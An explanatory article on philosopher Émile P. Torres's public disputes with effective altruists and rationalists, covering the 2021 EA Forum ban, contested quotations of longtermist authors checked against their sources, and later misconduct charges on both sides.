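# Émile P. Torres's public disputes with effective altruists and rationalists, 2021 to 2026

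## From insider to critic, and the first open quarrel in 2021

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian of ideas whose main subject is human extinction. They published as Phil Torres until 2022, so most documents from the early dispute use that name. For roughly the first ten years of their career, Torres belonged to the effective altruist community and shared its concern with the far future, but then turned against it. Since 2021 they have quarrelled publicly with its members over two questions, often argued together: whether certain ideas about the future are dangerous, and whether Torres, or the people responding to Torres, argue honestly.

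Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Much of its early work addressed global poverty. The overlapping rationalist community centres on the forum LessWrong and is concerned with clear reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an Asterisk magazine article critical of Torres, names the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as the community's founder.

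Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. Its defenders usually start from modest premises: future people matter, there may be very many of them, and present choices can affect their lives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Much of the dispute concerns the second part of this definition, because people disagree about what that potential consists of.

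Torres wrote two books as an insider. *The End* (2016) surveyed religious and scientific ideas about the apocalypse, and *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017) was an introduction to existential risk. Torres also posted as philosophytorres on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site, where their early comments are friendly. In one, Torres greets readers as "Friends" and asks for feedback on an article about what a Trump presidency would mean for global risk. In 2019 they spent a couple of months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. A University of Cambridge talk listing and the episode note for Goodpods' *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019) both describe Torres as a "Visiting Researcher" there.

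By October 2021 Torres was writing as "a former longtermist" in *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon that called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". But in *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to one of their critics, Torres accepts the word "longtermist" in one passage and rejects it in another. They seem to mean that people living in five thousand years should not have to deal with our nuclear waste, but that nobody has a duty to make sure enormous numbers of future people exist.

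### The mini-book

Torres set out the case in *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* (2021), a mini-book subtitled *The Case Against Longtermism*, which they announced on the EA Forum. The title quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at the time and had written the original definition of existential risk. Bostrom had described world wars and epidemics as "mere ripples" compared with the whole course of human life.

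Torres's central charge is that longtermism "has all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". The argument starts from total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in them, so a larger happy population makes a better world. Bostrom's estimates of the future population include vast numbers of people living in computer simulations. Even when multiplied by a minute probability, a population that large far exceeds the number of people alive now, so a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh a billion present lives. Torres argues that someone who took this seriously could justify almost anything. Their example is a nuclear attack that wipes out Germany to eliminate a tiny chance that someone there will end humanity. The example comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who has complained about Torres's use of it.

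Torres's other charges have the same source. Bostrom had counted any future that stops short of "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, and Torres argued that this definition tacitly includes transhumanism (the project of radically enhancing human beings) and the settlement of space. Torres also objected to the global surveillance that Bostrom explored as a defence against dangerous technologies, and compared the promised future to a religious paradise. They argued that longtermism favours giving to the rich over giving to the poorest, and so helps sustain white supremacy.

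Several Forum readers welcomed the criticism but could not tell what it targeted. One asked whether it was longtermism, Bostrom, utilitarianism or consequentialism in general. Torres answered that it was "Bostromism", meaning the web of moral claims in Bostrom's work, built mainly from total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Torres added that it had hugely influenced leading longtermists.

### Belfield's reply

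Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, came across the mini-book on a course syllabus and replied to it on the EA Forum on 8 March 2021. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield (2021) calls the mini-book "insightful and thought-provoking, as well as polemical" and grants that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true". He argues that longtermism has moved on, above all in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

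On total utilitarianism, Belfield points out that Ord also reaches longtermist conclusions from virtue ethics and from obligations to the past. On space and simulations, he notes that even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species, there would still be trillions of future people. Ord defines existential risk as the destruction of humanity's potential and proposes a "Long Reflection" in which humanity decides what to do with that potential. If humanity decided against expanding into space and enhancing itself, longtermists would not have to call that a catastrophe. On surveillance, Belfield thinks Bostrom is wrong to focus on individuals, because the dangers so far have come from states and large companies. Watching everyone would therefore add little safety and have serious downsides.

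Most of this argument is logically sound. A person can believe that the far future matters enormously without holding any of the three views Torres attacked, and a critic who writes as though "longtermism" entails them has overreached. But the argument does little to defend the longtermists who do hold those views, and Torres had named Bostrom's version as the target. Another Forum commenter had already made the general point under Torres's announcement, arguing that if most people in a movement hold an odd belief, a critic can fairly criticize the movement for it, even if the official definition leaves it out.

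Belfield's answer on surveillance is also weaker than it seems, because it depends on a judgement about where threats come from. He raises the harder case, in which anyone with a microwave oven could build a nuclear weapon, and promises to deal with it under his next heading. There he writes that such objections apply to every form of consequentialism and have well-known answers, but he never says what a longtermist should do in that world.

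The person who had put the mini-book on the syllabus, posting as jtm, found another gap in Belfield's argument. Belfield had tried to answer the problem of tiny probabilities by citing Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century and suggesting that good policies might cut the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. Jtm replied that a donation only changes the chance of getting such a policy. Fifty million dollars, for example, might make an arms control regime 1 to 5 per cent more likely. If Belfield's range means percentage points, these made-up numbers imply a risk reduction of 0.01 to 0.5 points. That is far above the billionths in Bostrom's examples, but it still means giving up certain present benefits for a small change in a probability, and jtm thought longtermists should admit that this trade is "part of the deal".

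Torres denied that Ord had repaired anything. They wrote that their forthcoming peer-reviewed paper would show Ord's view to be worse than Bostrom's in several ways.

### The thread turns personal

Half an hour after Belfield posted, John Halstead, another contributor to the Forum, turned the discussion from Torres's arguments to Torres's motives. He wrote that Torres accused longtermists of white supremacy on the flimsiest grounds and did so out of "personal vendettas". As evidence, he said that Torres spared longtermist former colleagues at CSER unless Torres felt slighted by them. He also said that he had once criticised Torres, who then spent much of two years calling him a white supremacist. The next morning he asked Belfield why CSER's staff kept working with Torres. A pseudonymous essay made similar accusations at greater length in 2022. Torres calls it "deeply dishonest" in *The “Mark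 Fuentes” Article Is Libelous*.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's co-director, answered on 9 March in a long, pained comment. He apologised for any part CSER had played in legitimising attacks on colleagues. His impression supported Halstead's. He wrote that remarks about his "whiteness" began only after he had publicly objected to how Torres described Halstead, Häggström, Ord and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He was not collaborating with Torres, but he refused to forbid his staff from doing so because that would go against academic freedom. He admired Belfield for engaging but worried that so much charity might reward a hostile way of arguing.

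About an hour later, Ó hÉigeartaigh added what he thought Torres had right. Longtermism and the study of existential risk grew out of elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought it fair to say that such a group would miss important values, carry its founders' biases and lack the legitimacy to plan for everyone else, and he wanted the field to look beyond utilitarianism. But he complained that Torres "salts the earth" for people inside the field who were trying to make the same case.

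Torres's undated replies survive in the fuller copy of *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. Two of Ó hÉigeartaigh's statements angered Torres most. In the first, he said Torres had told him he owed them an apology for not taking their side, though he marked this as his subjective reading of private messages. Torres called it a lie and posted screenshots. In the second, he wrote that Torres was never on CSER's staff and had "misrepresented" their position there on "various media (unclear if deliberate or not)".

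Torres replied that they had forgotten to update Facebook, "and only FB", for a few months, and had fixed it as soon as Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed it out. Ó hÉigeartaigh then said that LinkedIn still listed Torres as "Researcher at Centre for the Study of Existential Risk". Torres said they had forgotten the profile existed, noted that its home town was also long out of date, and promised to delete it.

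The disputed facts were minor, and the two sides nearly agreed on them. Torres had been a visiting researcher, and two profiles still listed a CSER post after the visit ended. One profile also left out the word "visiting", which made a short stay look like a job. Torres was wrong to say that Facebook was the only case, but nothing in the thread shows intent to mislead. Yet Torres kept accusing Ó hÉigeartaigh of lying, and asked how someone could "lie this much about a colleague and still have a job". In the same thread, Torres apologised for swearing and getting angry, and said that being lied about hurts.

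### What "white supremacy" meant

The angry exchanges reflected a disagreement about what "white supremacy" means. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that in ordinary use, a white supremacist is someone who believes that white people are superior and should dominate others, by violence if necessary. Some scholars of race use "white supremacy" to mean a political, economic and cultural system in which white people overwhelmingly hold power and resources. Such a system can exist even if no one in it believes in racial superiority. The mini-book gives the scholarly definition, but Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that elsewhere Torres usually left the term undefined and then insulted people for taking it in its ordinary sense.

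The charge rested mainly on a passage in Beckstead's doctoral thesis suggesting that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may do more for the far future than saving one in a poor country. Belfield had answered that longtermists favour future generations, not today's rich, and that it is odd to call a movement white supremacist when it speaks for people without a voice. But he had not quoted the passage, and jtm, who found it "very objectionable", thought he should have.

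Torres also applied the charge to a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's summary, Mogensen reasons that if total utilitarianism requires people to spread their help across the whole world, it must also require them to spread it across time, and most people who will ever live have not been born yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the paper an abstract exercise and thought Torres had read white supremacy into it.

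Other readers were divided. Dylan Balfour looked up the Beckstead passage and thought Torres was "not too far off the mark" in the scholarly sense, but insisted that this did not make Beckstead a white supremacist. One commenter doubted that the scholarly definition fits, since the rich countries include Singapore, Qatar and Taiwan. Another, Pablo, wanted people to stop using the term altogether. He argued that most readers know only its ordinary meaning, so the technical one lets a writer suggest that people are racists without asserting it.

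Torres told Halstead that the white supremacy claim was "not mine". They said they had consulted scholars of the subject, some at Princeton, and that all of them were appalled by Beckstead's words. Torres did not name the scholars, and consulting them did not make the claim any less Torres's own once it appeared in Torres's book. Torres also denied ever having called Halstead a white supremacist, and called his statement to the contrary "an egregious and defamatory lie".

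The distinction behind that denial is real, since a view can help preserve racial advantage even if the person who holds it bears nobody ill will. One reader who disliked the charge still concluded that the mini-book attacks certain conclusions of longtermism and does not label longtermists as white supremacists. Torres later drew the same distinction about Beckstead: "I'm criticizing an idea not the actions of particular people". But Torres did not keep to that distinction. In the same article, they made a claim about people's motives, a "sociological hypothesis" that longtermism appeals to wealthy white people because it gives them another reason not to care about suffering in the Global South.

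It is harder to tell from the thread whether Torres ever applied the label to Halstead by name. Halstead declined to link the piece he had in mind, and later said it called him "a racist", which is a different label. Aaron Gertler, the Forum's lead moderator, wrote that the piece was public and would have shown Torres's denial to be wrong, but he did not link it either.

### The ban and the warning

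Gertler announced on behalf of several moderators that Torres was banned for one year. He cited the swearing, the word "jerk" and the repeated accusations of lying. The moderators had looked at material from both sides, some of it private, and found Ó hÉigeartaigh's statements "open to interpretation but clearly not deliberate lies". Gertler said the ban had nothing to do with Torres's academic work, and that anyone could still post that work on the Forum and argue for it. He said the Forum had issued only two bans since its relaunch in 2018, not counting those for spammers.

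The thread drew comments through March and into late April 2021. The moderators announced the ban on 12 May, two months after the quarrel began, and barred Torres until 12 May 2022. A later essay wrongly dates the ban to 8 March 2021, the date of Belfield's post, but two separate copies of the Forum's records give the May date.

Along with the ban, Gertler issued Halstead a warning for making serious accusations without evidence, although Halstead had since shown him privately that they were, in Gertler's words, "broadly correct". Halstead protested that he had held back the Facebook messages because he did not think it right to publish a private exchange without Torres's permission. Torres had meanwhile asked Halstead for permission to release screenshots of their exchange, and called Halstead's complaint about persistent messages "very misleading". Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that if Halstead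 deserved a warning, he himself did too.

Gertler apologised, writing that "warning" had been the wrong word and that a general reminder with examples from several users would have been fairer. He also disclosed that he had had several unpleasant dealings with Torres. But he stood by the rule about evidence because of how the thread would look to an outsider, who might decide that Halstead was right and Torres wrong, or might equally decide that a popular insider had made unsupported accusations and the community had thrown out a critic for "wrongthink". Gertler was confident that the first reading was closer to the truth, but he accepted that an outsider would need to see evidence.

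## The disputed quotations of 2020 to 2022, checked against their sources

In the fifteen months after the Forum ban, Torres argued against longtermism in general magazines. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in July 2021, starts with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change is not an existential risk unless it runs out of control. Torres argues that such remarks follow naturally from longtermist arithmetic about future populations. The Aeon essay followed in October. In August 2022, Torres wrote *Understanding ‘longtermism’* for Salon, about the thinkers around the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* had just come out.

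Torres relied heavily on quotations from longtermists, and several of the people quoted, or their colleagues, complained that Torres quoted selectively, leaving out context that changed what the words meant. That complaint can cover misquoting, cutting something that matters, or quoting accurately but crediting the author with a conclusion the author never drew.

### Balwit's reply and "A Harmful Idea"

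Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a long reply on the EA Forum in December 2021. She argued that longtermism looks alarming in Torres's essays largely because Torres quotes selectively. Torres, still banned from the Forum, answered on LessWrong with "A Harmful Idea". The post reproduces roughly the first half of Balwit's text, with Torres's comments between the paragraphs.

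Torres began by saying that Balwit, who worked at the institute Bostrom ran, was "defending her boss' views", and called this an obvious conflict of interest. Torres added that popular Forum posts could win up to $500, then corrected this and apologised on learning that the prizes had ended. Readers had good reason to want to know where Balwit worked, since few researchers gain by criticising their director in public. But her employer has no bearing on whether Torres cut a sentence, which anyone can check against Bostrom's paper.

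Balwit was not always careful with Torres's words either. She wrote that Torres equates not calling climate change an existential risk with not caring about it at all. Torres asked where they had said that. In Current Affairs, Torres had made the weaker claim that climate change would not be "high up on the list of global priorities" for longtermists without a runaway scenario. Balwit granted that longtermists direct fewer resources to climate change than to AI or engineered diseases.

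### Bostrom's priorities

Her best-known example comes from "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper in which Bostrom estimates how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He concludes that, "for standard utilitarians", the first four priorities should "consequently" be to reduce existential risk. In Current Affairs, Torres dropped the opening phrase and presented the rest as following from "Bostrom's longtermist framework". Torres quoted the remaining words accurately and marked the omission of "consequently" with an ellipsis, but did not indicate that the start of the sentence was missing.

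Omitting the phrase makes Bostrom appear to be telling everyone what to do, when he is working out what one moral theory demands.

Torres replied that they were criticising the view Bostrom articulates, whatever he personally believes, and that they had gone on to explain how much it owes to total utilitarianism. They also pointed out that the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer writes about Bostrom's "view" similarly. Singer quotes Bostrom warning altruists against frittering away their limited generosity on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". That passage is much better evidence than the sentence Torres cut short. It is also conditional (*if* reducing existential risk does vastly more good), but it is plainly about where people should put their money. So Torres misquoted the sentence, but was broadly right that Bostrom ranks existential risk above other causes.

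Torres quoted the passage again in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future*, published in July 2022, seven months after Balwit's reply, and restored the omitted words "for standard utilitarians". Restoring them did not weaken the argument, because Torres had already spent several paragraphs explaining utilitarianism.

Balwit also objected to how Torres quoted Bostrom, who described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres's Current Affairs essay left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered Balwit that the phrase does "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's writings, while existential risk does a great deal.

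That is a reasonable point about how Bostrom sets priorities, but Torres had used the quotation to show callousness, and the omitted sentence is more relevant to that than any other in the passage. Torres still leaves it out of the July 2022 essay, and also applies the "misstep" line there to mass killing in Ukraine, although Bostrom was writing about the breakdown of global civilisation.

Balwit extended the complaint to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Balwit said that Torres had cut the assumptions framing their claims. Her defence is weaker here, because Greaves and MacAskill advocate strong longtermism as well as exploring it. They say that their conclusion follows from a much broader range of moral views than total utilitarianism, and they call it a matter "of the utmost importance".

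One of the figures Torres took from Greaves and MacAskill assumes 100 trillion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one part in 100 million, would then be worth a million lives. Torres imagined the two philosophers in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this amount, and said they would have to flip a coin. The example fairly illustrates a comparison they made themselves, though many readers will find the conclusion absurd.

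### Häggström's unease

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who devised the example of a nuclear attack on Germany, had a stronger complaint, because Torres left out part of his opinion. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström discusses Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in existential risk can outweigh a million lives. Torres accurately quoted him as feeling "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the argument literally as a guide to policy, but omitted the start of the sentence, where Häggström concedes that the reasoning is hard to fault and that in the abstract he is "inclined to accept it as correct". A page later, he says that he still accepts Bostrom's conclusion as a way of showing how much existential risk matters.

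A reader who saw only Torres's version would probably think Häggström opposes longtermism, which he does not. The cut did not help Torres's case, because a fear of what politicians would do with an argument is more worrying when it comes from a sympathiser who can find no flaw in the argument than when it comes from an opponent.

According to the pseudonymous essay that later collected several of these cases, Häggström complained to Torres in 2020, and Torres refused to correct the quotation. Torres rejects that essay as dishonest. Häggström's public objections are easier to establish. In 2021 he wrote that the passage came from a discussion that judges longtermism "mostly favorably", and that he found Torres's attempt to link longtermism with white supremacy "far-fetched, mean-spirited and weakly argued". That December he endorsed Balwit's reply and accused Torres of "disingenuous cherrypicking".

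Torres had meanwhile used the shortened passage again in Aeon. In "A Harmful Idea" they wrote that Häggström "captures this nicely", without mentioning that he disagreed with them. After Häggström objected, it was hard to treat the omission as a slip, though Torres's reason for keeping it remains unclear.

### Greaves and "the opposite direction"

In a 2020 interview, Greaves discussed how to do the most good with limited resources. She said there was a clear case for moving money from the rich world to the global poor, since a given sum does more for a poor person, but that longtermist thinking suggests "something else might be better still". Her clearest example was reducing the risk of premature human extinction.

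In the 2022 Salon essay, Torres quotes Greaves's remark about "something else" and adds "namely, transferring wealth in the opposite direction". The added words are outside the essay's quotation marks, so Torres did not invent a quotation. But the sentence begins with what Greaves "notes in an interview", so Torres presents the addition as her meaning, although she said something quite different a few moments later.

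A year earlier, Torres had quoted the same interview in Current Affairs with small errors, such as a "clear place" for such transfers where Greaves said a "clear case". Torres introduced Greaves there as another longtermist who had "explicitly endorsed" Beckstead's view about rich and poor countries. In 2022 Torres quoted the recording more accurately but gave a worse explanation of what Greaves said.

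Hayden Wilkinson, a colleague of Greaves, objected on Twitter in September 2022 that she had never advocated moving wealth from poor to rich. Torres replied, "Okay? Who said she did?" Torres may have meant "namely" to introduce their own inference, but a reader couldn't tell that from the sentence. The inference would be a bad one anyway, because someone who thinks pandemic prevention does more good than cash for poor families has not recommended taking cash from them.

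### Mogensen and Cowen

Torres drew the same kind of unsupported conclusion from a paper by Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher. In the passage Torres quotes, Mogensen suggests that, on a utilitarian view, any duty to help people who are badly off today is "trumped" by duties to improve the long-term future. Torres kept the reference to utilitarianism, so this quotation does not have the fault of the Bostrom one. But Torres then concluded that, by this reasoning, resources should move from African nations to Sweden. Mogensen had ranked improving the long-term future above helping the poor, but had said nothing about giving money to Swedes.

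Mogensen is not a utilitarian either, and leans towards theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. In much of his work, he asks what we would owe the future under different moral assumptions. In *What does the future ask of us?*, he starts with total utilitarianism, then considers the view that we have no moral reason to create happy people but strong reasons not to create miserable ones, and looks for a way to argue from that view that the distant future is important. Torres can still criticise what utilitarianism implies, but calling an implication that Mogensen worked out one of his "claims", as Torres did, blurs the difference between working out an implication and endorsing it.

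The Tyler Cowen quotation is harder to judge, because he does discuss giving to the rich. Cowen is an economist, and his 2018 book, *Stubborn Attachments*, opens with a defence of prosperity and individual liberty. In the passage at issue, he says that utilitarianism may "support the transfer of resources from the poor to the rich", because the rich may invest more profitably. For example, if the rich earn 8 per cent a year, the poor earn 1 per cent, and a fifth of the rich's gains eventually reaches the poor, then the poor receive 1.6 per cent, which is more than they would have earned themselves.

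The poor are worse off at first. If they hand over $100, they lose that money and the $1 a year it was earning, and get back only $1.60 in the first year. If the rich reinvest everything they keep, the payments grow, and on these figures the poor come out ahead after roughly 30 years. About 20 lines after the opening claim, Cowen adds that if we have "a deep concern for the distant future", it matters less that most of the benefits come late.

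Torres joined the two clauses into one quoted sentence that Cowen never wrote, in which utilitarianism seems to favour moving resources from poor to rich "if we have a deep concern for the distant future". It is unclear whether Torres marked the join, because the critic who raised the case mentions an ellipsis but reproduces the words without one.

Even an ellipsis would not adequately warn readers of a 20-line gap. Still, the spliced sentence is a fairly accurate summary. Cowen does say that if later benefits are not discounted, it is easy to find cases where utilitarianism favours redistribution to the wealthy. But the splice omits his reason, which is that poor people in the future would gain, and the fact that he is describing an economic scenario built on made-up rates of return.

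### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Torres returned most often to a passage by Nick Beckstead, and the quotation itself is mostly accurate. Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) defends the thesis in its title, and the disputed passage applies it to saving lives. He argues that saving someone in a rich country may have larger "ripple effects" on the future, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he says, saving a life matters about equally in rich and poor countries. But once the far future is taken into account, he finds it "more plausible" that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

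Torres printed the whole passage in Current Affairs, including the closing condition, and shortened it in the 2022 Salon essay, marking the cut and keeping the condition. Balwit nevertheless called it a "particularly egregious example of selective quotation". She objected that Torres had judged a 198-page thesis by a few sentences and had left out Beckstead's record as an early member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Beckstead had given to global poverty charities while living on a graduate stipend.

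Torres answered that a good person can make an argument with terrible implications. That seems right, and Beckstead's donations don't determine what his argument implies. The passage's brevity isn't much of a defense either. Torres says the passage follows directly from the main argument, and it does if one accepts Beckstead's assumptions about innovation and productivity.

The problem is in Torres's summaries. In Current Affairs, Torres wrote that Beckstead claims "we should actually care more about people in rich countries than poor countries". Beckstead had written about the effects of saving people, not about how much to care about them. A rescuer might save a doctor first because the doctor can treat the other casualties, without thinking that a doctor's life is worth more in itself.

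Torres had attributed to Beckstead the view that "we should give to the rich rather than the poor". Beckstead also objected to this, replying to Torres in a Facebook comment that he did not believe it and that the passage did not imply it. The passage concerned effects per life saved, and saving a life costs far less in a poor country.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one. A donor with $1 million could save 200 people in the poor country or one in the rich country. The donor should choose the rich country only if saving that one person does more than 200 times as much good, future effects included, as saving one of the others. If it did ten times as much good, the poor-country donation would still do 20 times as much good overall.

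Calling lives in rich countries "substantially more important" to save therefore does not imply "give to the rich". But Beckstead's reply depends on the actual costs. His theory does not cap the ratio at 200, and someone who believed that innovation in rich countries steers the next million years might put it higher. Torres came close to conceding the practical point in "A Harmful Idea", where they describe longtermism as favouring giving to the rich "unless contingent circumstances mean that we should do otherwise". Torres objects to this dependence on circumstances, comparing longtermism to a theory under which we should kill babies, except that doing so happens to be impractical.

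The objection is strongest when saving either life would cost the same. If a single dose of a drug could go to a patient in Sweden or one in Malawi, Beckstead's passage favours the Swede, other things being equal. Torres adds that many poor countries are poor partly because of colonialism, so the rule would make a past injustice a reason to help its victims last. Beckstead could reply that he weighs all lives equally, including those of the many future people who would benefit. This disagreement is about ethics, so quoting the passage more fully would not resolve it.

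### How far Torres's defence reaches

In Torres's defense, they often quote at length, link to the originals and urge people to read them. This answers much of the complaint about Beckstead, whose passage any reader of Current Affairs could compare with Torres's summary. It is a weaker answer to the complaints about Bostrom and Häggström, whose sentences Torres quoted only in part, since few magazine readers follow a link to check whether a quotation began mid-sentence.

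Torres also says that the scholars they consulted about white supremacy had access to Beckstead's whole chapter. That would count against the charge that Torres judged Beckstead on a few isolated sentences, but it has no bearing on the other five authors.

Other philosophers have made similar criticisms of longtermism, and Torres is right that these deserve weight. In an October column carried by Common Dreams (2021), Singer credits Torres with the point that longtermism can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" while offering a rationale for almost anything that helps humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. He compares the danger to the uses Lenin and Stalin made of Marx, though he says he is not suggesting that any current longtermist would countenance atrocities. Crary (2023), in Radical Philosophy, argues that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and leaves harmful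 social and economic structures unexamined. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the critique as one person's grudge, but neither philosopher's argument depends on the claim that Greaves proposed taking money from the poor.

Torres's best argument is that critics may hold a theory to its implications even when its authors reject them. Philosophers often do this, and it justifies much of what Torres wrote about Bostrom's arithmetic and Beckstead's case of equal costs. It also allows Torres to use Mogensen's paper against utilitarianism. But the conclusion has to follow from the theory, and the critic has to say who is drawing it. With "transferring wealth in the opposite direction," the conclusion doesn't follow, and Torres doesn't say who is drawing it. The argument doesn't answer Häggström's complaint, because Torres was reporting what Häggström himself thought and left out the half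 in which he agreed with Bostrom.

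## Charges of misconduct on both sides, 2022 to 2024

In the autumn of 2022 Torres and their opponents began accusing each other of misconduct. These accusations are harder to check than a quotation from a book, because much of the evidence consists of private emails, video calls and deleted comments.

### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER published "Democratising Risk" in December 2021. The paper argues that the study of existential risk lacks a rigorous and safe method. In the EA Forum post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how far the reviewer identified with effective altruism. She also reported fears of losing money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, though she and Kemp did not know whether those fears were justified.

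On 9 September 2022 Torres tweeted that they had been one of the paper's three original authors. According to the tweet, the three had already finished a penultimate draft when someone told Cremer and Kemp that Torres could not be part of the collaboration. "I was removed. Forcibly," Torres wrote. Four days later an anonymous Forum user used this account to argue that Cremer and Kemp had deceived readers by hiding a co-author whose reputation might explain the paper's bad reception.

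Cremer's answer contradicted both of them. She had joined in December 2020, when Torres and Kemp had what she called a very early draft, and she thought its tone and content needed major rewriting. Nobody had told her not to work with Torres, though she said someone might have told Kemp. She recalled that she and Kemp parted ways with Torres because they wanted a very different paper, expected the collaboration to be difficult, and were surprised when Torres published large parts of the draft as the mini-book. On video calls, the three agreed to remove Torres's sections and cite the mini-book where the paper drew on it. The critics she had complained about didn't know of Torres's early involvement, so it could not have caused their hostility.

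Torres thanked her "for correcting the record" and apologised "if I'd misremembered some of this". In another comment that day, posted under a pseudonym, Torres wrote "I withdrew". By June 2024 Torres was writing that the three of them had "disbanded the collaboration" and was defending Cremer and Kemp against the charge of misleading anyone.

Torres has in effect dropped the claim of forcible removal. The one remaining difference is that Torres said in 2024 that the mini-book came out after the split, while Cremer gives it as a reason for the split. Kemp might know of an instruction that Cremer never heard about. But CSER's co-director had publicly refused in March 2021 to forbid his staff from working with Torres, so an order from him, at least, seems unlikely.

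### Who founded Giving What We Can

On 11 October 2022 Torres posted a Twitter thread accusing MacAskill of taking credit for other people's work. One example was Giving What We Can, the charity-pledge organisation that MacAskill says he co-founded with Toby Ord. MacAskill said in a 2016 talk that he met Ord in 2009, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has a copy of the organisation's site from 2007.

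Both dates are right. But Ord also described the organisation's early history in the same talk, and his slide lists an essay and a commitment in 2005, the "seeds of an organisation" in 2006, two years of iteration, and "Meeting Will. Launch." in 2009. The archived page is consistent with this history, since its sidebar lists services that the organisation "will offer".

The philosopher Robert Long pointed to the slide and asked whether Torres had checked with Ord or the organisation first. Torres replied, "It's not an accusation, it's a question". That is hard to accept when the question appears in a list of alleged credit-taking and the answer was already in the talk Torres was citing. MacAskill helped to launch a public organisation from Ord's idea, and Ord calls him a co-founder. People can argue about whether "co-founder" is the best word, but nobody concealed anything.

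Nathan Young, a Forum member who says he is fond of Torres, later complained of a double standard. By his count, Torres had written roughly 20 tweets about an out-of-date job on MacAskill's academic page, although Torres's own LinkedIn profile still listed CSER. Young thought both outdated listings were accidental.

### The Bulletin article

The next dispute reached a much larger audience. On 22 November 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, published *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022), an attack on the treatment of climate change in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Torres objected above all to MacAskill's "best guess" that even after 15 degrees Celsius of warming, the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions".

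Freethought Blogs' *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces replies Torres obtained from two researchers. Timothy Lenton, who directs the Global Systems Institute at Exeter, called the claim "complete nonsense" and said that even 3 degrees of warming would bring major challenges for farming and habitability. Kemp said it was "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse on the grounds that farming would survive in some places. Torres introduced Kemp as a CSER researcher who had written with Lenton, without mentioning in that sentence that Kemp had also drafted a paper with Torres.

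Torres had the stronger argument about crops. A reader who attacked other parts of Torres's article in the comments agreed with Torres on this point. The lethal limits for crops are around 45 to 47 degrees, but according to the reader, the risk assessment that MacAskill relied on dealt mainly with heat during flowering, when 30 to 34 degrees can destroy nearly the whole yield without killing the plants.

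The same reader objected to Torres's claim that longtermists paint a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis. In sources that Torres had linked, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours warned that climate change could destabilise society and put millions into poverty, and Halstead called it "one of the most important problems in the world" before arguing that other problems were more neglected. Torres can argue that longtermists rank climate change too low, but these sources do not support calling their view of it rosy.

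The charge of misconduct concerned the book's acknowledgements, where MacAskill thanks 30 scientists and a research group for help with climate. Torres reported writing to all the scientists and alleged that five had not been consulted. Dawn Stover, the Bulletin's contributing editor for climate, put this to MacAskill's team before publication. They answered that they had consulted four of the five. They said the fifth had no time to give feedback and that they had credited that person by mistake, which they promised to fix in future editions. The Bulletin printed the charge with an editor's note giving the team's side, and also tweeted the charge.

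Halstead had worked on the book, and according to Torres the acknowledgements say that he "essentially coauthored" the parts under attack. The next day, Halstead posted an open letter to Stover on the EA Forum. He wrote that accusing someone of research misconduct is serious, and that the magazine should correct the article and the tweet and apologise. By his account, the Bulletin refused to do either because the editor's note provided "balance", and never explained why the tweet did not need correcting. On 28 November the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) was still promoting the article in its newsletter, under the label "Opinion". Torres says that the magazine made two minor corrections, one for an editor's error and one for Torres's own, but does not say what they were.

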